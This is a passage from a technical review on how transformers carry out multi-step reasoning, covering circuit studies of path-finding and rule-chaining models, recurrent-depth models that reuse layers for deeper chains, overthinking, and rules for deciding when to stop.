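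Models' answers on a path-finding task suggest a similar stall. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave language models graphs in which several branches of equal length lead away from a starting point. The model had to name the first step toward a target at the end of one branch, without writing out any steps. When fine-tuned models were tested on longer branches than those in training, most of their wrong answers were points on the correct branch. The models seem to have worked backward from the target but stopped before reaching the first step. Because this evidence comes from the models' answers rather than their hidden states, it doesn't show whether any layers were still available when they stopped.

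Comparing accuracy on provable and unprovable queries can narrow down why a model fails before anyone trains a probe. If the model stalls partway through a proof or runs out of layers, the query is left unproved, so errors should fall mainly on provable queries. If it settles on an answer too early, it could make errors on both provable and unprovable queries, depending on the shortcut it uses.

The intermediate conclusions in the table apply only to forward chaining. A model that merges rules wouldn't mark B or C as proved on the way to E, so researchers would need to probe for merged rules, for example by testing whether a token records that A implies C. If that model stalled, it might form rules that each cover six steps but never join two such rules.

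The readout could also fail at greater depths even if the model doesn't. A rotation fitted on problems up to depth 6 may not suit the hidden states of a depth-12 problem, and the confidence would then fall at intermediate layers for reasons unrelated to the proof. Fitting a second rotation on deep problems would test for this. If the missing conclusions reappeared, the original readout would be at fault.

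## Circuits found in trained models and where they stop

Several groups have worked out much of the algorithm inside small transformers by reading and changing their hidden states and attention weights. A circuit is the set of components that carry out such an algorithm, and knowing the circuit can show how deep a problem it can handle.

Most of these models find paths through graphs, which amounts to chaining one-condition rules from a fact to a query.

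### Climbing a tree one level per layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder on binary trees with 16 numbered nodes. The input lists the tree's 15 edges, then a leaf as the goal, then the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each, and about 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

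The model writes out a path, but choosing the first step is much like answering directly. The root can have two children, only one of which leads to the goal, so the model must work out the route before writing any of it.

The model works backward from the goal, which is easier than working forward because every node has only one parent. In layer 1, the attention head copies each edge's parent onto the token for its child, and copies the goal to the last token of the input. In each later layer, the head attends to the edge that ends at the node most recently copied to the last token and copies that edge's parent there, so six layers can trace back five edges.

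One of the example trees in the paper consists of two long branches from the root, node 9:

```
9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11   (goal)
9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2
```

Climbing from the goal would give this sequence at the last token:

| Layer | Node found | Edges climbed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 |

The model has to choose between nodes 1 and 7, but the climb ends at 15, three edges short of node 1.

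To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues took pairs of trees that had the same node at a given height above the goal but otherwise differed. If the head in layer 4 only supplies the node three edges above the goal, swapping its output between two trees that share this node should not matter. For paths of up to five edges, such swaps preserved almost all of the model's performance. On longer paths, the account still held for the first four layers, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model give wrong answers with high confidence, so those heads must do something else when the goal is far away.

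One of their jobs is to join partial paths. Some tokens, such as commas, carry nothing that the task needs, and the model uses them as working memory. Each of these "register tokens" picks a node and climbs from there while the last token climbs from the goal. The choice of node can't depend on the goal, which comes later in the input. For the tree above, the pieces after layer 4 might look like this (the exact division is made up for illustration):

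- last token: 11, 10, 12, 6
- first register token: 6, 0, 15, 13
- second register token: 13, 5, 1, 9

The pieces overlap at 6 and 13, so the two remaining layers could join them into the full path.

Brinkmann and colleagues checked whether the model relies on these pieces by replacing the register tokens' hidden states after layer 4 with states from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect at five, and a large effect beyond that. Part of the model's success on long paths comes from a cruder mechanism in the last two layers, which favors children of the current node that have children of their own. It can't choose between nodes 1 and 7 at the root of the example tree, because both have children. But it works well on many long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for side branches.

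The five-edge limit therefore applies to the climb from the goal, not to the whole model. The model's accuracy on longer paths does not show generalization to unseen depths, because the random training trees also included long paths.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, retrained the model and confirmed these findings, though they note that nobody has fully explained how it joins the pieces. They also found that, away from the main path in the original data, a child's number was always larger than its parent's. With this flaw removed, the model still got 99.9% of the paths right.

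The flaw mattered much more when they asked for a single label for whether the root connects to the goal. Accuracy was 80–90% on the flawed data but only 50–60% on the corrected data. Training on whole paths seems to help because the model can learn the easy parts first, which it can't do with a single label. It learned to predict the nodes nearest the goal, then the earlier ones. This may also partly explain why Vompa and Tammet's models learned to answer directly so much better when also trained on written proofs.

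### Merging sets of reachable vertices

Climbing one edge at a time uses up layers quickly. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues found a circuit that can cover much longer distances. The model is given a directed acyclic graph, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and must name the next vertex on a path from start to goal. In the main experiments, the model had six layers with one head each, and every token could attend to every other. The graphs had up to 41 vertices.

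The difficulty measure is "lookahead", defined as L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|), where |P| is the length of the path to the goal and |Sᵢ| are the lengths of the other branches from the start. If the goal is ten steps away but every other branch ends after two, L is 2, because the model can find the right first step by ruling out the others. Lookahead can therefore be much smaller than proof depth.

Each vertex's token holds a set of vertices that can be reached from it. (Some of the trained models searched backward and stored the vertices that lead to it.) In every layer, a token can attend to a vertex at the edge of its own set and add that vertex's set. On the chain 1→2→…→9, the record for vertex 1 could grow as follows:

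| Layer | Vertex 1 reads from | Reachable vertices on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 2, which already has 3 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 3, which already has 4 and 5 | 1–5 |
| 4 | 5, which already has 6 to 9 | 1–9 |

The other vertices do the same in parallel, so the distance can double. After ℓ layers, a record can cover up to 2^(ℓ−1) steps. With six layers, that is 32 steps, compared with five for the climbing circuit.

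Saparov and colleagues analyzed models without assuming this algorithm. They changed attention weights one at a time and kept those that affected the model's answer, directly or through later layers. They then changed individual input tokens to find what information each of these attention operations depended on. This gave a map of the computation for each problem, and they counted a problem as explained only if an unbroken series of merges covered every vertex on the path. They found such series in trained models but not in a randomly initialized one.

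A model trained on lookaheads up to 20, the maximum for this input size, was almost perfect throughout. Another trained only up to 12 could also solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing beyond that. A lack of layers can't easily explain this, since both models had six. The likely reason is that many of the merges were smaller than they could have been. In layer 4 of the example, vertex 1 could read from 3 instead of 5 and get only as far as 7. The circuit is the right kind for deeper problems, but six layers leave enough room for small merges on paths of up to 12 steps, so training doesn't penalize them, even though they become a problem on longer paths.

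Training also had to include enough hard problems. Simple random graphs usually have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a model trained on them did poorly even at a lookahead of 5. The near-perfect model was trained on graphs that Saparov and colleagues built to spread lookaheads evenly and remove easy cues.

Larger graphs were harder to learn even with this data. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models 14 times for each maximum graph size, with 236 million examples per run. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that reached 99.5% training accuracy fell close to zero. Larger models didn't fix this. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, they reached an early plateau sooner, but their size had no clear relationship to the training needed to get past it. These models were wider rather than deeper, so the result doesn't conflict with the gains that Vompa and Tammet got from adding layers.

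Having the model write out its steps solved only part of the problem. In one version, the model received the vertices that a depth-first search had visited so far and predicted the next one. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but larger graphs still took more training. In another version, the model first chose a visited vertex with an unexplored neighbor and then named that neighbor. On large graphs, models did well on the first part and poorly on the second. Writing steps removes the need for more layers on longer paths, but the model still has to find the right edge in a long list.

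Merging is more restricted in an ordinary decoder, where tokens can't attend to later ones. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) derives that, for chains of between 2^(L−1) and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps, whether a decoder with L layers can solve them depends on the order of the facts. With three layers, both limits equal four. A four-step chain is solvable if its third link comes after the second and fourth, because the third can then collect both. The last token takes the first step in layer 2 and gets the other three from the third link in layer 3. In a random order, this happens a third of the time. A trained three-layer model solved all three-step problems, 46.1% of four-step ones and 25.1% of five-step ones, which fits the predicted limit fairly well.

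### Two steps but not three

*A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models* (Pirozelli and Cozman, 2025) describes a model that stops much earlier. Modus ponens is the inference from A and A→B to B. Each input has an initial letter, a final letter and a shuffled list of one-condition rules. In the two-step version, the answer is "true" if two rules can be chained forward from the initial letter and two backward from the final letter, and "false" if only one can be chained from each end. The final letter never follows from the initial one, so the task tests chaining but not whether a query is provable.

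They trained BERT-style networks from scratch on 900,000 two-step problems. Almost all networks with two to six layers exceeded 99% accuracy, and even one layer was enough with 48 attention heads. Accuracy on new problems often stayed at chance for a long time, then jumped suddenly. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, saw a similar jump in a three-layer transformer, which at first guessed between relevant and irrelevant chains, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy.

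On three-step problems, however, the networks became almost perfect on the training problems but failed on new ones. Pirozelli and Cozman tried several network sizes and training settings, for up to 10,000 passes through the data. Because the networks had trained on three-step problems, this is a failure to learn that depth at all, rather than to generalize to an unseen one.

Pirozelli and Cozman propose that in the two-step networks, attention heads detect individual rules, such as "e→b", and the feed-forward network checks whether the detected rules form a valid combination. Their simplest count gives 26 × 650 × 25 = 422,500 combinations for two steps and 649 times as many, about 274 million, for three. If the network must learn each combination separately, this increase could explain why the networks stop at two steps.

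The count probably overstates the difficulty, because most of these combinations contain rules that don't connect. A network that only had to recognize connected chains would need 26 × 25 = 650 patterns for two steps and 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 for three. The tree-climbing model doesn't need a separate pattern for each chain, because its heads match any node to the edge that ends in it.

The direct evidence for matching and aggregation is also limited. Pirozelli and Cozman removed parts of a network with three layers and four heads per layer. Removing either one head in layer 2 or all four lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 50%. Removing the feed-forward network in layer 3 lowered it to 51.3%, while removing the one in either earlier layer left it at about 90%. The network needs that head and the layer 3 feed-forward network, but the removals don't show what either computes. In another network,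 the attention patterns followed the chain when the first rule it read was relevant. When the rule was irrelevant, the patterns didn't explain how the network got the answer. The networks also reached at most 93% accuracy on problems containing a letter they had never seen in training, as one would expect if they had learned particular letter combinations.

Maltoni and Ferrara saw a similar failure on a more conventional task, in which a model had to decide whether a rule such as A→E followed from five others. A six-layer model trained on 150,000 problems with only true-or-false labels got nearly all of those problems right but was close to chance on new ones.

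When it wrote out its steps, a network with two layers, one head per layer and no feed-forward parts learned the same task from 3,072 problems. Once the network has written "A→", an attention head finds the rule that starts with A and copies its conclusion, B. The network then copies B again as the condition of the next rule. The same two operations work for every step, so a longer chain needs no extra layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, a theoretical study from 2025, gives an even stronger result for trees. Gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to write paths in either direction, including on trees it hasn't seen.

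That doesn't mean Maltoni and Ferrara's network would handle unseen depths. Its output always had room for exactly five rules, and it identified some tokens by their position in the input, so a six-rule problem would not fit the format. Maltoni and Ferrara also observed the network's attention without changing it, which makes their evidence for the circuit less direct than Brinkmann and colleagues'.

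Circuit studies of pretrained language models cover similarly short chains. *A Implies B* (2024) found separate groups of attention heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B that locate the relevant rule, move information about it, process the facts and choose the answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) covers only problems that the models solved, with chains of one or two rules. Qwen3 solved about 75% of the problems, while Llama-3.1 and Mistral solved 35–40%. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads that support written deductions, mainly on synthetic problems. None of these studies shows where a pretrained model's circuits would stop working on longer chains.

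### Predicting failures from a mechanism

If researchers have understood a circuit correctly, they should be able to predict which problems it will get wrong. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*. They trained small encoder-decoder transformers, with two layers in each half, to add one to a binary number. This is a comparison case, since the input contains no rules, but the task still has a depth, because the carry has to go further when the number ends in more ones. For example, adding one to 1011 gives 1100: the ones at the end become zeros, the zero before them becomes a one, and the rest stays the same.

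A model that wrote numbers in the usual order seemed to find where the carry ends, copy everything before that place, and then write a one followed by zeros. When the researchers corrupted digits the model had already written, it could still complete the number correctly. When they changed its position signal as it wrote, it started writing the one and the zeros in the wrong place, so it was tracking positions rather than carrying digit by digit.

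This method should fail on a number made up entirely of ones, such as 111, because there is no zero in front for the carry to change. The model did fail on every such number, typically by writing one zero too few (100 instead of 1000). Such errors made up 91% of its failures, which is the basis for the paper's claim to predict 91% of failure cases.

The circuit suggests that the model fails on numbers made up entirely of ones because it lacks a special case for them. These numbers also have the longest possible carry for their length, so looking only at accuracy by depth could make the failure at maximum depth look like an inability to carry far enough.

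Zhang, Tigges and colleagues also trained models to carry out a few steps of listing a tree's nodes in order. For two steps, a model could copy the root from a convenient place in the input. For three, that no longer worked, and the model instead drew on results it had already written. A model can therefore score perfectly at one depth with a method that fails at the next.

### Rules with several conditions

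The path-finding results apply directly to chains of one-condition rules. Saparov and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". Training again became harder as the problems grew.

They suggest that transformers might use a similar circuit for general reasoning, with each fact's token storing everything provable from that fact. This circuit fails when rules have several conditions. In the theory about Ada, "young" alone proves "quick", and "kind" alone proves "calm". Merging the two sets gives "young", "quick", "kind" and "calm", but not "wise", which needs both "quick" and "calm". Merging is enough when every rule has one condition, because two facts together then prove only what each proves alone. For other rules, a model would also have to store what pairs or larger groups of facts prove, and the number of possible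 groups soon becomes impractically large, as it does for rule composition.

Working backward is also harder with rules. In Brinkmann and colleagues' trees, each node has one parent, so the last token only has to track a single path. A rule with two conditions splits the search in two, and both parts have to succeed. If several rules have the same conclusion, the model must also track alternatives, only one of which has to succeed. Path problems also usually guarantee that a path exists, so the model doesn't have to recognize unprovable queries.

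A circuit that proves statements forward from the facts avoids the problem with sets, because it only needs to record what it has proved so far. Vompa and Tammet found signs of this in models trained on rules with up to three conditions, but they didn't test it by changing the hidden states. None of the circuit studies above traces how a model checks that all of a rule's conditions are met before applying it.

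The failures at finding paths in graphs probably carry over to general rule reasoning better than the successes do. Path-finding is the special case in which every rule has one condition, so a model that can reason with any set of rules must also be able to find paths in large graphs. If a training method can't teach a transformer to do that, adding rules with several conditions is unlikely to make the task easier.

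## Reusing the same layers for deeper chains

The tree-climbing transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed repeats one simple operation, copying the parent of the node it last found, but it had to learn that operation separately in each layer. In an ordinary transformer every layer has its own parameters, so layer 7 can't use a step that training has put only in layer 3. If no training problem needs a seventh step, layer 7 may never learn to perform one. A recurrent-depth model avoids this by applying the same block of layers repeatedly:

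h(r+1) = f(h(r)), for r = 0, …, R − 1

Here h(0) contains the input vectors, f is a block of L layers, and R is the number of passes. The output layer takes h(R) as input. The model performs L × R layer computations in sequence but has parameters for only L layers, and R can change after training. For example, a four-layer block trained with 8 passes performs 32 layer computations, and running it for 16 passes increases this to 64.

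If each pass through the reused layers performed one round of forward chaining, a proof of depth 12 would take 12 passes. The iterative ProofWriter also repeats a single step, but it writes each conclusion as text, while a recurrent-depth model keeps its conclusions in the hidden states.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that, on several synthetic reasoning tasks, a k-layer block applied L times is nearly as accurate as an ordinary model with kL layers, each with its own parameters. They also proved that T passes through a block can reproduce T steps of written reasoning, though training may not find the parameters that do so.

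### When the second fact is out of reach

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained recurrent-depth models to chain facts stored in their weights. The input contains no rules, so the study serves as a comparison case. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Yoko Ono was his spouse. An ordinary model tends to recall the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones. If only the early layers store the fact about Lennon's spouse, the model can't recall it after identifying Lennon.

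The two-hop test used 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The model trained on every fact individually, but its two-hop training questions used only 95% of them. The test questions combined facts from the remaining 5%. An ordinary four-layer model failed completely. A model that applied the same four layers twice generalized, but only after about 7,000 training epochs. Applying them four times reduced this to about 2,000.

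Kohli and colleagues compared the two-pass recurrent model with an ordinary eight-layer one, which performs the same number of layer computations. Using the logit lens, they could read the intermediate entity from the ordinary model's hidden states only from about layer 7 onward, and the final answer never appeared. In the two-pass model, the second pass could use the same stored facts as the first. After corrupting the first hop, they could help this model recover the final answer by restoring the correct hidden state at any single layer of the first pass.

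When the rules are in the input, every layer can access every rule, so this exact problem doesn't arise. But the later layers may still lack the operation that matches a proved statement to a rule's condition.

### Longer chains with extra passes

For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities, 10 relations and a block of four layers. The model reads a starting entity and a list of relations, and training corrects only its final answer. Training begins with single facts and two-hop questions. When accuracy on new two-hop questions reaches 95%, three-hop questions join the training data, and so on until the model fails to reach the threshold. Better models therefore also train on longer chains, which makes their scores hard to compare. To remove this difference, the researchers also trained several models on the same data, with chains of up to 12 hops:

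| Passes in training | Training data | Longest chain in training | Longest chain solved with extra test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | depends on the model's progress | 13 | 17 |
| 8 | depends on the model's progress | 16 | 24 |
| 6 | same for all models | 12 | 14 |
| 8 | same for all models | 12 | 19 |
| 2–8, sampled | same for all models | 12 | 19 |

The models did poorly on longer chains when they ran for only as many passes as in training. Extra passes helped only the models trained with more than four passes.

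The model in the last row uses a random number of passes for each training batch, drawn from a Poisson distribution and limited to between 2 and 8. With the same data, it does as well as the model with a fixed count of 8. When the curriculum can continue, it learns longer chains than any fixed-count model. Kohli and colleagues conclude that the maximum number of training passes determines how far a model can go beyond its training horizon, and that sampling helps it use that range.

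Another of their experiments supports this less. They varied the block size from 4 to 8 layers and the maximum number of sampled passes from 8 to 16, then divided the longest chain each model could solve with at least 60% accuracy by the longest it had learned in training. Neither change raised this ratio consistently. The ratio was about 1 for models that had learned only two-hop questions, and it rose as training chains got longer. RuleTaker's jump between training horizons of 2 and 3 looks similar, though the tasks are very different.

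The pace of learning suggests that the models learned a step they could repeat. The model with sampled passes took over 1.3 million updates to master chains of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19 hops. A model already trained on up to 20 hops needed as few as 50 updates on 21-hop questions to exceed 90% accuracy. Ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than recurrent models with the same number of layer computations, and didn't generalize to longer ones.

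Results were much more impressive on an earlier version of the data, where models trained on up to 40 hops also did well at 80. But when Kohli and colleagues replaced hidden states in a 60-hop example, they found that mainly the last few relations affected the answer. In that dataset, the same relation could lead from different entities to the same one, so the last few relations could almost determine the answer regardless of the starting point. In the final dataset, each relation maps different entities to different entities, so paths that follow the same relations from different starting points can never merge.

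Training can also be unreliable. Kohli and colleagues set the output matrices in each layer to zero at the start, so that a pass initially leaves the hidden states unchanged. With ordinary random starting values, five runs of a five-pass model differed widely. One gained nothing from extra passes, another improved steadily, and the other three improved to varying degrees but got worse with too many passes. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found similar variation in binary addition. Accuracy on numbers longer than those in training had a standard deviation of 9 to 12 percentage points across runs of recurrent models, compared with less than one point for ordinary models.

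### Why too many passes can hurt

A model trained on 12 hops with 6 passes must cover about two hops per pass if it follows the whole chain. At that rate, seven passes should be enough for 14 hops and ten for 20, so something other than the number of passes must limit how deep a chain the model can follow.

After each pass, Kohli and colleagues measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for any other answer. The margin rises, peaks, and then declines as the passes continue. The peak is lower for longer chains, so the decline can more easily make the answer wrong. This loss of accuracy from excess computation is called overthinking. The margin declines more slowly in the model with sampled passes, but that model stops improving on longer chains beyond about 15 passes.

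Exact forward chaining would not overthink, because applying the rules again leaves a finished set of conclusions unchanged. A trained block only has to give good answers after the number of passes used in training, and small errors can build up if it keeps running. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, work this out mathematically for a simplified transformer that decides which vertices of a graph are connected. The graph is in the input, and its edges work in both directions, like pairs of one-condition rules A→B and B→A. After t passes, the hidden state is

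H(t) = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) · (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

The matrix P spreads information from each vertex to its neighbors, and each pass triples the number of times P has been applied. All entries of E are equal, so E contains no information about the graph. Training determines γ. If γ is below 1, each pass also weakens the information about the graph relative to E.

Training normally makes γ slightly less than 1, because this reduces the error from information that hasn't spread far enough by the last training pass. The effect compounds with each further pass. If the factor in front of the bracket is 0.91 after three training passes, it falls to 0.75 after four, 0.41 after five, 0.07 after six and 0.0003 after seven. The model eventually labels unconnected vertices as connected.

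The number of passes therefore has to fall within a limited range. With too few, information hasn't reached the far end of a path, and with too many, false connections appear. In one example, a block trained with three passes on four-vertex paths found every connection in 16-vertex paths after six passes, but failed with fewer or more. Training with more passes brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range, which resembles Kohli and colleagues' results. But this model has no feed-forward networks and uses a simpler form of attention, so overthinking in their models may have a different cause.

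*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* tried to prevent it with a gate that mixes each new state with the old one:

h(r+1) = z · f(h(r)) + (1 − z) · h(r)

At the start of training, z is about 0.12, so the model keeps 88% of the old state. After training with 5 to 8 passes on deciding whether one node leads to another, the model could run for 20 passes without losing accuracy on paths it could solve. The paper attributes this to the gate, but a version without it averaged 71% on paths longer than those in training, only four points below the gated model. The gate's clearest benefit was consistency, since accuracy without it ranged from 62% to 76% between runs.

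### Deciding when to stop

A model could avoid some overthinking by stopping once it has an answer. A common rule is to stop when the output barely changes from one pass to the next, but Kohli and colleagues found that this often stops too early, while the model is still uncertain. They therefore added a test of confidence. If pₜ is the distribution over possible answers after pass t, the model stops when both of these hold:

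- KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) < 0.01
- H(pₜ) < 3.00

KL measures how much the distribution has changed, and the entropy H measures how spread out it is. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 3.00 corresponds to an even choice among about 20 answers, so the entropy test for confidence is fairly lenient. Still, the combined rule made better use of passes, running more of them on longer chains, and gave more accurate answers than the KL test alone.

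The rule would need changing for proofs. A choice between "provable" and "unprovable" has an entropy of at most 0.69, so it would always pass the confidence test. A stricter threshold might not be enough, because a model that defaults to "unprovable" until it finds a proof could be confident and stable for several passes while still working through the rules. It might be better to check whether any statement in the theory is still changing from unproved to proved.

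Models can also learn when to stop, but those in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* learned to stop too early. Trained with a penalty for extra passes, they averaged about 3 passes on one-hop paths and only 4.5 on paths of 8 to 12 hops, and their accuracy was at chance from 8 hops on.

*Think Deep, Speak Once* also uses learned stopping, with a recurrent block on top of a frozen language model. The model stopped after an average of 3.6 passes on ProofWriter and 5.2 on RuleTaker, which the paper takes as evidence that the model adapts to the difficulty of the rules. The averages can't show this without results by proof depth. The model also used 7.8 passes on a small language-inference test where it got only 55.2% right, so a high count may simply reflect uncertainty.

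### A shared layer for rules in the input

Vompa and Tammet applied recurrence to the rule problems themselves. They compared one layer applied eight times with eight separate layers, training both on RP problems up to depth 6. Both models had two-way attention and learned from direct answers, written proofs and r2 pairs. With feed-forward networks included, their direct accuracy (%) on problems with up to 30 predicates was as follows, averaged over three runs:

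| Test problems | One shared layer, 8 passes | Eight separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| LP, depths 0–6 | 95.9 | 89.1 |
| LP, depths 7–12 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| LP*, depths 7–12 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| RP, depths 0–6 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| RP, depths 7–12 | 76.5 | 73.4 |

Sharing the layer improves accuracy on LP at depths seen in training but makes no clear difference at unseen depths. The three-point gain on RP is within the variation between runs. The gain at seen depths depends on the feed-forward network, since without it the two models score 85.9% and 85.2% on LP. A single layer that performs the whole computation may need both attention to find the conditions and a feed-forward network to check that they hold.

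The lack of improvement may be because Vompa and Tammet never increased the number of passes. If each pass performs one round of forward chaining, eight passes would stop at depth 8, just as eight separate layers would. A model that solved every problem at depths 7 and 8 and guessed on the rest would score 66.7% overall, close to the 63.4% their model scored on LP. The higher scores on RP and LP* don't fit this explanation, so there the model must cover more than one round per pass or use cues to the answer.

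Readouts after each pass show a similar difference between samplers. On depth-6 problems, the shared model's confidence settles before pass 6 on RP, but only at pass 6 or later on LP. Vompa and Tammet take the early answers on RP as a sign of shortcuts and the later ones on LP as support for forward chaining. Merging rules or working from both ends of a chain could also produce early answers. More passes should let the model reach deeper proofs on LP if it does chain forward there, but they may not help on RP if it mainly uses shortcuts.

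Other results support the idea that sharing weights isn't enough without extra passes. Kohli and colleagues' recurrent models also struggled beyond their training horizon until they ran for longer. More layer computations aren't enough on their own either, as Vompa and Tammet's ordinary 16-layer model showed. But the two studies differ in too many ways to show that extra passes would have the same effect on rule problems:

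| | Kohli and colleagues, same-data test | Vompa and Tammet |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | facts in the weights | facts and rules in the input |
| Finding the next step | the question lists the relations in order | the model must find rules that apply |
| Conditions per step | one | one to three |
| Shared block | four layers | one layer |
| Feedback in training | final answers | final answers and written proofs |
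| Training horizon | 12 hops | depth 6 |
| Passes at test time | increased | always 8 |

A direct test would be to run the trained shared layer for 12 or 16 passes on the same deep problems. This could still fail because of overthinking, since the layer was trained with a fixed number of passes. Using a version trained with a sampled number of passes would make the test fairer.

### Other chains in the input

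The closest tests that add passes use graphs and simple stories. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, the graph model trained on paths of 1 to 5 hops and solved paths of up to 8, provided it had at least one pass per hop. With one pass fewer, accuracy fell to chance. The design guarantees this drop, because attention can only move information between neighboring nodes. At 10 hops, the standard graph model stayed at chance no matter how many passes it made, while a wider version reached 84%. An ordinary transformer scored 77% at 6 hops and was at chance from 8 hops onward.

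The story task is more like rule reasoning, because the model has to find the relevant sentences itself. The model reads shuffled statements about family relations, some of them irrelevant, and checks whether a proposed relation follows. After training on chains of 2 to 5 relations, it scored at least 66% at lengths 6 and 7 with enough passes, but was close to chance at length 9. Increasing the number of passes from 12, the training maximum, to 20 made no difference. An ordinary transformer with about four times as many parameters scored within two points of it, so here recurrence reduced the number of parameters needed but did not improve generalization to longer chains.

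In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied how sharing layers changes what happens inside the model. Their input lists the links of a 16-node cycle in random order, and the model must follow a given number of them from a starting node. Training covered all the lengths in the test, so the experiment doesn't measure generalization to longer chains. A four-layer block applied eight times learned the task in all five runs, while an ordinary 32-layer model failed in all five. But at a lower learning rate, the ordinary model succeeded in four of five runs.

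In the recurrent model, probes could usually read the intermediate nodes one after another over successive passes. In the ordinary model, the nodes all became readable close together near the end, between layers 26 and 30 in a four-hop example. When Sesodia and colleagues replaced the recurrent model's state partway through with one from a different starting point on the same cycle, the model continued from the new state and gave the corresponding answer. Sharing layers therefore seems to encourage a step-by-step procedure.

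Most runs trained with 16 passes covered about one link per pass, while models trained with only four passes covered several links in each. Sesodia and colleagues didn't test whether those models could follow longer chains if run for more passes.

Feedback during training can also discourage a model from learning a repeatable step. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* corrected the graph model's answer after every pass instead of only the last, and accuracy on 10-hop paths fell from 84% to about 50%. On 12-hop paths, the model scored 65–69% after a single pass. No information could have travelled that far by then, so the model must have learned to guess from other features of the graph. Written proofs had the opposite effect in Vompa and Tammet's models, probably because they show the model the conclusions each step can reach, while correcting the final answer early rewards guessing before the proof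 is complete.
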